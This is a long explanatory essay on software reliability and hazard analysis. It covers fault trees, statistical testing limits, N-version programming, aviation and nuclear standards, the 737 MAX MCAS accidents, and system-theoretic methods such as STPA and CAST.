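Engineers had already extensively tested the FIREWHEEL spacecraft's control program of about 1,200 lines, but fault tree analysis revealed that an unexpected condition in the environment could have led to the loss of the spacecraft. A similar analysis of 6,000 lines of shutdown software for a Canadian nuclear plant took three work months, compared with 30 work years for full verification. It found no errors, but the engineers added checks that made the program more robust.

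The comparison of effort is a little unfair because full verification covers every function, while the fault tree covers only listed hazards. NASA also warns that the effort would probably grow faster than the length of the code. Programs that do several things at once are harder still, since the danger may depend on which task finishes first.

### How long a test would have to run

Another approach is to run the program and count the failures. If it handles K inputs an hour, and each has the same small probability p of triggering a fault, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is:

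P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

If a program processes K inputs an hour and has probability p of giving a wrong answer to each, its failure probability follows the usual formula for a part with a constant failure rate λ, with λ equal to Kp. A flight control program may process ten inputs a second, or 36,000 an hour. To fail no more than once in a billion hours, it can give a wrong answer to only about 3 inputs in 100 trillion.

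A program at that limit would run on one computer for an average of a billion hours (114,000 years) before its first failure. Butler and Finelli use a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000 computers.

Littlewood and Strigini ask how confident a tester can be after t₀ hours without a failure. For someone with no previous opinion about the program, the answer is:

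P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 good hours, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of surviving another billion. The number of failure-free hours required depends on what the tester wants to claim:

| Claim | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| The program has an even chance of running for another billion hours | 1 billion |
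| With 95% confidence, it fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion |
| With 99% confidence, it fails less than once in a billion hours | 4.6 billion |

A tester who trusts the program from the start can reach a high reliability estimate with less testing, but nearly all the confidence then comes from that initial trust. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, a tester whose median estimate of the time to failure is a million hours would raise it only to 1,001,000 hours after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure.

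Fixing faults during testing makes a program more reliable, but with diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

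For another program, Butler and Finelli extended the trend to their one-in-a-billion target. To reach it, programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Even this estimate assumes that no repair introduces a new fault.

### Programs written separately

Hardware engineers get very low failure probabilities by multiplying larger ones, and software engineers hoped to do the same. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification and a voter compares their outputs. If three programs fail independently, each with probability p, the probability that a majority fails is about 3p².

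Suppose each program fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. According to Butler and Finelli, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million if the programs are independent. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

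The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst got 99% of the cases right. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times the number expected if they were independent. In two cases, eight of them failed at once. The failures of individual pairs show how uneven the overlap was:

| Pair of programs | Failures of each | Expected together if independent | Observed together |
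|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 0.03 | 71 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 |
| 6 and 24 | 1,149 and 260 | 0.3 | 0 |

Every time program 8 failed, program 20 failed too, although they were written at different universities. A system that happened to pair programs 6 and 24 would have done much better.

The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson did not attribute any of the shared faults to the specification.

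Two programs can fail on the same input even if their programmers make unrelated mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each program's failure probability is 1 in 10,000, so multiplying the two probabilities gives a 1 in 100 million chance that both fail. The true figure is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000, which is a thousand times higher.

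Knight and Leveson's experiment used one problem and short programs, written mostly by people with little professional experience. It shows that the assumption of independent failures can be badly wrong, but not how wrong it would be for aircraft software. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that separate versions are useless, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that using separate versions can improve reliability to some extent.

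A system with a safe state may not need a majority of its programs to be correct. The railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden turned red if two programs disagreed, which protected passengers unless both programs made the same mistake.

More experiments would not settle how independent the failures of extremely reliable programs are. Butler and Finelli note that if two programs failed together once in ten million hours, a test lasting a century would probably end without a joint failure.

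Cost also used to limit N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program because language models have made them cheap to write. Versions from a single model might well share its misconceptions, so the experimenters should count joint failures, as Knight and Leveson did.

### The case for putting a number on software

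Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers need software reliability figures to show that they have reduced a system's risk as far as is reasonably practicable. He considers producing them possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. Where it is possible, a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to make the system safer.

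Littlewood and Strigini agree that it is unreasonable to exempt software if everything else in a risk assessment has a failure probability. They object to figures like one in a billion. They say engineers can often make accurate predictions for more modest targets, provided the tests resemble real use.

A reactor's shutdown system is a good candidate for statistical testing because it acts only when something else goes wrong. Its target is a probability of failure per demand, and testers can simulate demands much faster than they occur. To support a figure of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, they need about 30,000 demands without a failure. If each takes ten minutes, ten simulators running continuously can finish in about three weeks.

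A Bayesian analyst who starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely would need fewer failure-free demands. After n demands without a failure, the expected failure probability is 1/(n + 2), so about 10,000 successes bring it down to 1 in 10,000. Under British nuclear guidance from 1991, assessors were never to assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software.

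The hard part of estimating a failure probability from tests is choosing realistic demands. Brookhaven National Laboratory, working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has drawn test cases from the accident sequences in a reactor's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). It has also developed a Bayesian network that uses the quality of the development work to estimate how many faults remain in the software, then converts that number into a failure probability. The network can use evidence that test results leave out, but it relies on experts to judge how much good development work reduces the number of faults.

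One further proposal is to pair a full program, A, with a much simpler one, B, that makes only the essential calculations. B may be simple enough to be perfect, meaning that it has no fault that could ever cause a failure. The system can fail only if B is imperfect, so:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Multiplying A's probability of failure by B's probability of having a fault is easier to justify than multiplying two failure probabilities, because whether B has a fault doesn't depend on the input. If A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of having a fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million.

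The 1% is hard to justify. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a developer's last n programs were all successful, the probability that the next one will be is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The developer would therefore need 98 perfect programs in a row. A proof of correctness could be stronger evidence, but in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no practical problem for which proofs gave almost complete assurance. Researchers have since proved an operating system kernel and a compiler correct, but a proof still can't show that the specification describes the real world properly.

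### What aviation and nuclear regulators do instead

Aviation standards grade how carefully software was developed, not how often it will fail. Littlewood and Strigini quote DO-178A, the 1985 aviation software standard, as explaining that available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the required level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes almost the same explanation from a later standard.

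DO-178C, published in 2011, has five design assurance levels. The worst effect of a failure determines the level:

| Level | Worst effect | Objectives to meet | How thoroughly tests must cover the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition must be shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement must run |
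| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

Level A requires at least three tests for a decision with two conditions, such as "if the aircraft is on the ground and the lever is down". Both conditions are true in one test, and a different condition is false in each of the other two.

Designers use a fault tree's minimal cut sets to help set these levels, which determine how much care each program needs. If one software error could cause a catastrophe by itself, the function needs level A. If two independently developed functions would both have to go wrong to cause one, aviation guidance allows level B for both, or level A for one and level C for the other.

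No software level corresponds to a measured failure rate. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, along with stricter testing and more independent checking. The FAA's hardware limits for hazardous and catastrophic failures differ by a factor of 100, and nobody has shown that the extra work makes software failures 100 times rarer. An aircraft's calculated failure probability of 10⁻⁹ therefore usually leaves out software faults. *Design for Validation* quotes a British aviation official who admitted that his authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

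The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concentrates on common-cause failures. Under a 1993 policy, it expects a plant with digital protection equipment to consider what happens if one software fault disables every identical channel. The plant usually has to show that something different, such as an older analogue system or an operator with separate controls, can still do the job.

In 2023 the commissioners widened the policy to let applicants use risk information and justify measures other than diversity. The control room generally still needs independent displays and controls for critical safety functions, though an applicant can propose an alternative. NRC staff added the change to their review guidance in 2024.

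An analyst can estimate how much a software fault would matter without knowing how likely it is. As with the broken pumps at Davis-Besse, the analyst sets the shared software failure to "true" in the fault tree and recalculates the chance of core damage. The unknown probability matters little if that chance hardly changes, but if it rises a thousandfold, the plant needs a different backup or very strong evidence about the software. Littlewood and Strigini consider this worst-case calculation the minimum for any risk assessment that includes a computer.

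### When the order of failures matters

Computers often have to respond to events in a particular sequence. As Walker (2009), in *Pandora*, explains, ordinary fault trees have no simple way to represent this. A dynamic fault tree adds gates that do:

- **Priority-AND:** the event above occurs only if the inputs fail in a given order.
- **Spare:** a backup takes over when the main part fails, and may fail more often once it is in use.
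- **Dependency:** one failure causes others, either always or with a set probability.

Bell's water heater needs a priority-AND gate, with the relief valve first and the controls second. If both failures are rare and happen at constant rates, each order is about equally likely, so the probability is half that of an ordinary AND gate:

P(valve first, then controls) ≈ ½ × 0.0876 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0044

This is the 0.44% a year calculated earlier for a heater tested yearly, where the average unavailability λT/2 already included the factor of a half.

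The analyst now has to find "cut sequences", which are ordered lists of failures, and their number grows quickly with the number of parts. Ten parts that each either work or fail have 1,024 possible combinations of states, but they can fail in almost ten million sequences. Analysis programs usually convert the tree into a Markov chain, a model of how the system moves from one state to another, but the chain can become too large to solve.

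Basgöze and colleagues reduce the work by solving each order-dependent branch separately and replacing it with a single basic event. In *Dynamic Fault Trees Analysis* (2017), Elderhalli, Hasan and colleagues simplify the tree first and prove by computer that its meaning has not changed. This cut the number of states in their five test trees by up to a factor of six.

Both methods require constant failure rates for the basic events and leave out repairs. They also assume that two parts never fail at the same instant by chance, although identical programs can fail at the same instant because they share a fault. An analyst has to add the shared software fault as a separate event, and a dynamic tree does not help find its probability. Knowing the order of events may not be enough either. If a program needs a signal within a tenth of a second, knowing that the signal came before the command does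 not show whether it came soon enough.

### The A320 event of October 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots, injuring several people. Airbus announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data used by the flight controls. About 6,000 aircraft in service needed a fix. Most went back to an earlier version of the software for the computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, while some older aircraft needed new hardware.

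Engineers would normally class a fault caused by radiation as a hardware failure. Butler and Finelli list alpha particles among the causes of physical failures and say that software is not subject to them. Yet for most of the fleet, the remedy was different software. If Airbus's explanation is right, the event belongs under an AND gate:

- The computer sends a wrong command if both of these happen:
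  - A particle changes a value in its memory
  - The software uses the changed value without detecting the error

The particle strike and the software weakness both pass the counterfactual test, so it makes little sense to ask which was the "real" cause. The useful difference for the fault tree is that the particle strike has a rate, which depends on altitude and solar activity, while the software weakness is a house event, switched on in every aircraft with that version.

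A failure probability for software can be meaningful when particles change bits, because those changes are random. Engineers can change thousands of bits on purpose and count how often the program catches the error. Suppose a dangerous change happens once in 100 million flight hours. If the software never catches it, the rate of wrong commands is 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the software catches 99% of such changes, the rate is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The test gives no information about the program's other faults.

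Leveson describes an analyst who used a fault tree in the 1980s to trace how changing a single bit would affect the program in a weapon's fuze. Some of these changes could have armed the weapon too early, so the designers made the program detect the error and turn the weapon into a dud.

A particle strike, like the suspected spark on TWA Flight 800, may leave no trace, so investigators may never be able to prove that one caused the movement. Changing the software was still sensible, because a program that accepts corrupted data is dangerous whatever caused the movement.

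### Components that learn from data

Suppose an aircraft uses a neural network to find the runway in camera images. The network's developers set its millions of numerical weights by training it on examples, then usually freeze them. Like other software, the frozen network always gives the same answer for the same image, and its failure probability depends on which images it receives.

Methods that examine code are much less useful for neural networks. Tracing backward from a false runway detection leads through millions of multiplications to almost every pixel, with no condition like "below 15 degrees" for an engineer to check. A single image may also run nearly every line of the program, so full test coverage of the code is easy to achieve and is weak evidence that the network works correctly.

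Aviation regulators are therefore shifting their attention to training and test data. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency opened a consultation on its approach, which requires "learning assurance". A developer has to define the conditions in which the component will operate and show that the training and test data represent them. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for artificial intelligence treats systems that have finished learning separately from those that keep learning in service, because the latter can change after testing.

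Even with good data, the number of test landings limits how low a failure rate testing can support. If the network guides 10,000 landings without a mistake, that supports a failure rate below about 3 in 10,000 landings, provided future landings resemble those in the test. Ten thousand video frames from one approach are much weaker evidence, because they all show the same runway in the same weather.

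Some researchers want to assess general-purpose AI models in a similar way to nuclear reactors. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), proposes that assessors work systematically through a model's possible hazards, trace how each could lead to harm, and rate the likelihood and severity of that harm in bands. Assessors would also record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate so that others can challenge them.

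Probability bands suit the thin evidence better than precise figures. But a reactor's shutdown system faces a fairly stable set of demands, while people can ask a general-purpose AI model almost anything and may change what they ask once they learn what it can do. A failure rate measured one month may not apply the next. The assessors also have to look for causes that could make several safeguards fail together. If a developer uses a second copy of the model to check the first one's answers, the analyst should not multiply their failure probabilities, because the copy may accept mistakes it would have made itself.

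## Analysing accidents in which software did what it was specified to do

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other after their flight control software responded to false sensor readings as Boeing had specified. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed south-east of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

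The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) is high. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

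The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what happened on the Lion Air flight. The left sensor read about 20° higher than the right one. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds. The pilots reversed the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, and five seconds after they stopped, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. It did so more than 20 times in the last six minutes of the flight.

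A fault tree for the accident needs only one gate:

- The pilots lose control if all of these happen (AND gate):
  - The sensor in use gives a falsely high reading
  - MCAS acts on that reading alone
  - MCAS acts again after each correction by the pilots
  - The pilots neither reverse the movement fully nor switch off the electric trim in time

The sensor is the only component that failed. The two MCAS events are specified behaviour, so an analyst would enter them as house events, switched on in every aircraft of the type. In the terms of the 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook*, MCAS had a command fault, meaning that it worked properly but at the wrong time because of a wrong signal. Fault trees have been able to represent such events for decades, but nobody drew this tree before the accidents.

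### How the hazard class decided the analysis

The Indonesian KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) explains why Boeing did not draw a specific fault tree for an unintended MCAS command in normal flight. Boeing had classed this hazard as "major", and manufacturers have to produce fault trees and failure modes and effects analyses (FMEAs) only for the two higher classes, "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

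The class also set the reliability that MCAS needed. According to KNKT, 737s had 25 false stall warnings around take-off in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, mostly because of angle-of-attack failures. That is about one per 10 million hours, which compares with the limits as follows:

| Class | Highest rate allowed per flight hour | A single sensor that fails at about 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
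| Major | 10⁻⁵ | Passes by a factor of 100 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | Borderline |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | Fails, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe anyway |

The single sensor would therefore have passed a fault tree analysis easily if Boeing had kept the "major" classification. KNKT argues that a "hazardous" classification would have ruled it out, and estimates a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ from one failure in the MAX fleet's first 500,000 flight hours, with two sensors per aircraft. However, a single failure is weak evidence, and the sensor's failure rate over the longer record is right at the limit. Only a "catastrophic" classification would clearly have forced a redesign.

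The tree would still have shown engineers that, after one sensor failure, preventing an accident depended on the pilots. With a sensor failure rate of 10⁻⁷, keeping the accident rate at 10⁻⁹ required crews to respond wrongly no more than once in 100 times. False readings set off MCAS on three known flights, the two that crashed and the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. If crews failed only once in 100 times, the chance of two crashes in three such flights would be about 1 in 3,400. Unless many other false activations went unreported, crews must have been failing much more often than that.

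Boeing did class the hazard as "hazardous" in less usual manoeuvres, such as steep, tightening turns. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined how the safety assessment met the stricter limit. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the assessment multiplied the probability of the system failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in that part of its flight range. The system could then meet the limit with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁷. The team objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure comes from guidance on choosing flight tests and is not a standard way to meet a safety limit.

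### The pilots in the analysis

The "major" class rested on four assumptions, which Boeing used for all its models and which agreed with FAA guidance:

- Pilots would readily recognise an unintended movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately trim away any heavy force on the control column.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

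Boeing tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause the movement. On the accident flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response.

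FAA guidance for test pilots often assumes one second to recognise a fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) team found no studies to support these figures. Test pilots, who know which fault is coming, use the figures to decide how long to wait before recovering, but Boeing used them to predict what an airline pilot would do.

The assumption became much more important when Boeing changed the design. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27° per second and originally stopped at 0.6°, after about two seconds, so the movement would have been the same whether the pilot reacted quickly or slowly. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5° at low speed, which took about nine seconds to reach. The size of the movement then depended on how quickly the pilot stopped it. Two full activations without a correction were enough to use up all 4.2° of nose-down travel.

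The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column within two seconds, as Boeing expected, but did not use the trim switches until MCAS had run for ten seconds. After the first officer took over and made trim inputs that were too short, the pull on the column reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds the regulation allows.

On the previous flight, a different crew took 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations to recognise the problem and switch off the electric trim. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit had helped them by warning the captain that the aircraft was diving.

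The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim too, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance and they reported that the hand-operated trim wheel did not work. The flight data suggest that they turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The wheel gets harder to turn as speed and imbalance increase. Members of the JATR team who used Boeing's engineering simulator noticed that it did not reproduce the force needed to turn the wheel.

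Boeing had some warning that slow pilot reactions could be fatal. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and judged the result catastrophic.

Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations during development. They decided that these were no worse than a single one, because the pilots would trim out each movement before the next. Any claim that a better method would have prevented the accidents has to account for this, because they had considered the hazard and misjudged it by relying on the same assumption about pilots.

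A separate Boeing study of combined failures did not correct the mistake. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it examined only the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Boeing calculated that this combination was rarer than "extremely improbable" and did not update the study after adding MCAS. But MCAS made a false reading from one sensor dangerous even if the other sensor worked. A fault tree analyst would have reduced the pair to a minimal cut set containing only the false reading.

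### Where the official bodies disagree

The accounts conflict on whether Boeing tested the larger 2.5° movement in a simulator. One passage in KNKT's report says it did not, but another says Boeing evaluated the low-speed case in its simulator and rated it only "minor". The NTSB also reports new simulator evaluations after the change. If Boeing did run these tests, its mistake was in the conditions it tested, since neither account mentions a test with the sensor's false alerts or with repeated activations.

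The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers check their assumptions about pilots against all the alerts that a failure could cause. The JATR team went further and criticised the decision to rely on pilots before trying to remove the hazard, which it said went against Boeing's own instructions for safe design. It also thought MCAS might count as a stall identification system. Under FAA guidance, a single failure should not set off such a system, whatever the hazard class.

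The sharpest dispute concerns the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's final report of December 2022 gave MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the most probable cause. The NTSB agreed that the probable-cause statement should include these commands, but wanted it to add that the crew could have recovered by managing the event appropriately. Both claims can pass a counterfactual test, because the commands and the inadequate response may both have been necessary for the crash. The NTSB's claim is harder to establish, because the crew used the cutout switches and then found the aircraft too difficult to trim by hand. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the agency's earlier recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions.

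The two countries' investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. Ethiopia blamed an electrical or manufacturing fault, while the NTSB and its French counterpart blamed an impact, most likely with a bird. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repair shop had most likely miscalibrated a replacement sensor. These causes require different repairs, but they all come under the same basic event in the fault tree, and MCAS would have responded to each in the same way.

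### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, who had helped develop software fault tree analysis in the 1980s, came to think that accidents like these needed a different theory, which she set out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and her book *Engineering a Safer World*. She treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe as long as its controllers, whether people, computers or organisations, keep it within certain limits. An accident happens when they do not, which is possible even if every part works as specified.

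Each controller gives commands, receives feedback, and chooses its next command according to a "process model", its current picture of the thing it controls. Many accidents occur because that picture is wrong. On the 737 MAX, this was true at three levels:

| Controller | Its picture | The actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS | The angle of attack is dangerously high | It was normal, and the sensor was wrong |
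| Pilots | Their manuals and training did not mention MCAS | MCAS would act again after each correction |
| FAA specialists | The safety documents described a limit of 0.6° | Boeing had raised it to 2.5° at low speed |

An ordinary fault tree could include all three rows as events. Leveson objects that analysts looking for failures are unlikely to think of them, because the sensor is the only thing in the table that is broken.

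### STPA: looking for unsafe commands in a design

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies this theory to a design before an accident. The handbook that Leveson and John Thomas published in 2018 has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, the hazardous states that could lead to them, and the limits that the system must respect.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what commands what and which feedback comes back.
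3. For each command, look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, and why the system might not carry out a safe one.

For MCAS, the loss is the death of people on board, and the hazard is a nose-down movement that the pilots cannot overcome. In the control structure, MCAS commands the stabiliser and gets its feedback from the angle-of-attack sensor. The pilots can command the stabiliser too, and they also control the elevator, the movable surface behind it. The analyst then goes through four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

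| Type | The command "move the stabiliser nose-down" |
|---|---|
| Missing when the aircraft needs it | MCAS gives no command as the aircraft approaches a stall |
| Given when it is dangerous | MCAS gives the command while the angle of attack is normal |
| Too early, too late or out of order | MCAS gives it again before the pilots have undone the last movement |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | MCAS keeps moving the stabiliser until the elevator can't hold the nose up |

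The second and third rows describe the accidents. An analyst would turn each into a requirement and look for ways the design could violate it.

MCAS must never command nose-down movement while the angle of attack is normal. It could do so if a bird hits the sensor or a technician calibrates the sensor wrongly, because the software has no second reading to compare. The analyst can see that the design depends on one sensor without knowing the probability of either event.

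MCAS could command more nose-down movement before the pilots had undone the last. This could happen if they released the trim switch too soon, because even brief use of the switch reset MCAS, or if they were busy with other alarms and did not realise why the control column was getting heavier. The requirement is that the total movement never exceeds what the pilots can hold with the column.

Boeing's changes after the accidents closely match these requirements. MCAS now activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and is limited so that the pilots can override it with the column. The FAA (2021) likewise treated the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as separate safety issues.

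The match is not a fair test of STPA, since anyone who derives the requirements today knows how the aircraft crashed. KNKT points out that an FMEA would also have found the dependence on one sensor. STPA is more useful for analysing the repeated commands, because the reset was a deliberate feature and would not appear in a list of how parts can fail.

### CAST: explaining an accident

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies the same ideas after an accident. In her 2019 handbook, Leveson divides it into five parts: collecting the basic facts, drawing the control structure that should have prevented the loss, examining each controller's role in the loss, looking for weaknesses that affected the whole structure, and planning improvements. For each controller, the investigator asks why its actions seemed reasonable at the time.

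In March 2016, Boeing decided to make MCAS more powerful and began proposing to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked automatically in the background, that crews would not normally encounter it, and that existing procedures covered a malfunction. The FAA agreed, but they did not discuss the kind of failure that caused the crashes.

For the FAA, the question is what its engineers knew about MCAS. The JATR team found the description of the system scattered across several documents. The safety assessment covered the software requirements only up to revision C. Boeing added the low-speed movement in revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The FAA had at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing staff authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people, and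 the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers.

An investigator looking for weaknesses across the whole structure would notice that important information was not passed on. A change in the software did not lead to a new safety assessment, a new discussion of the manual or another review by the FAA. A fault tree of the flight itself would stop at the sensor, the software and the crew, so it would not show these omissions.

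Unlike the methods that accident investigators developed for testing causal links, CAST does not require the investigator to show that a factor probably made a difference. The JATR team believed that more FAA involvement would likely have led to a safer design. This is plausible, but the FAA had accepted the same assumptions about pilots that misled Boeing. An investigator could use CAST to find such factors and then apply the Australian investigators' test of influence to each before reporting it as a contributing factor.

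### Comparing STPA with fault trees

Several researchers have tried STPA on systems that already had fault trees. In *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues (2014) applied it to the H-II Transfer Vehicle, a Japanese craft that carried cargo to the International Space Station. They compared the results with the fault tree analysis Japan's space agency had used in designing and certifying the craft. STPA found every hazardous scenario in the fault trees, as well as additional causes. However, the comparison favours STPA because the method's developers carried out the new analysis and judged the outcome.

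Leveson and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2014 using the worked example of an aircraft's wheel brakes in ARP 4761, the aviation industry's guide to safety assessment. The guide's analysis leads to requirements such as keeping the probability of losing all wheel braking during a landing below 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight. STPA leads to requirements such as preventing the crew from braking before touchdown. An engineer needs both kinds, since a reliable brake can still come on at the wrong moment. The number of requirements each method produces is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

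The best-controlled study is by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) of the University of Stuttgart, who had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. They identified more software safety requirements with STPA but took longer. The students were not experienced analysts, and the study was not entirely independent because the researchers' group was developing software tools for STPA.

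Leveson has also described a trial by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in which experts in several methods analysed the same nuclear plant system. They did not know that a real incident had occurred with that design, and by her account only the STPA team found the scenario behind it. This blind test is much stronger evidence than a list of extra hazards, because the scenario had actually happened. But the test covered only one incident, and a different one might have favoured a different method.

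Sulaman and colleagues (2019) got a more neutral result when they applied both STPA and FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system. The two methods found largely the same types of hazard, though FMEA was better at finding component failures and STPA at finding software errors. On this evidence, STPA is a useful addition for systems that depend on software, but there is little reason to give up older methods for other systems.

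### What STPA leaves to the analyst

STPA does not produce probabilities. Leveson considers this an advantage, because nobody has good figures for software errors or for mistakes in a specification. But engineers still have to decide what to fix first. STPA can show that MCAS might act on a false reading or fail to act near a stall, but not which is more likely or how much a second sensor would help.

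STPA also has no natural stopping point. A system with 50 commands and four types of error has 200 combinations, many of them unsafe in several circumstances, and each unsafe command can have many causes. Fault tree analysts also choose where to stop, but they can stop at parts for which failure data exist. An STPA team has to judge for itself when further scenarios are no longer worth the time.

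Two teams may also draw different control structures and find different problems. A Boeing team applying STPA to MCAS in 2016 might well have listed the repeated commands, noted that pilots would trim out each one, and closed the item. STPA would have made that assumption easier for an outsider to see and challenge, but to find out that it was false, Boeing needed to test ordinary airline pilots in a simulator with a failed sensor and all the resulting alarms.

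### Combining the methods

EPRI has built a procedure that uses each method for what it does best. HAZCADS (Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems), which it developed with Sandia National Laboratories, works roughly as follows:

1. Use STPA to list the unsafe commands that a plant's new digital equipment could give.
2. Find where each would enter the fault trees of the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, adding new events where necessary.
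3. Set the unsafe command to "true" and recalculate the plant's risk.
4. Use the size of the increase to decide how strong the safeguards must be.

Step 3, like the worst-case calculation for a shared software fault, does not need a failure probability for the software. If several unsafe commands could share a cause, such as a misunderstanding in the specification, the analyst should also set them all to "true" at the same time. Grading them one at a time could miss most of the danger, as it would have at Davis-Besse.

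Step 3 would have required Boeing to ask, regardless of hazard class, what happens on a flight when MCAS receives a false reading. The answer would have been that only the pilots' response prevented a crash. However, an analyst who assumed the pilots were perfectly reliable would still have calculated a risk of zero.

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory have published a related method, RESHA, for digital systems with several redundant channels. They build a fault tree of the hardware, use STPA to identify the software failures, and add these to the tree. The tree's minimal cut sets then show where one software fault could disable every channel.

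Regulators have begun to accept STPA, mostly alongside older methods. NuScale Power used a hazard analysis based on it for the control systems of its small reactor, whose design the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission certified in 2023. In the car industry, the standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction and describes STPA as one way to look for them. SAE International, an engineering standards body, published a recommended practice for using STPA on cars in 2022.

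Civil aviation has been slower to change its methods. The JATR team urged the FAA to develop methods that could identify interactions like the one between the angle-of-attack sensor and MCAS, but did not name a specific method. The FAA's 2024 circular on system safety does not require STPA. Manufacturers still begin by assigning each failure a severity class, which determines how much further analysis they have to do.
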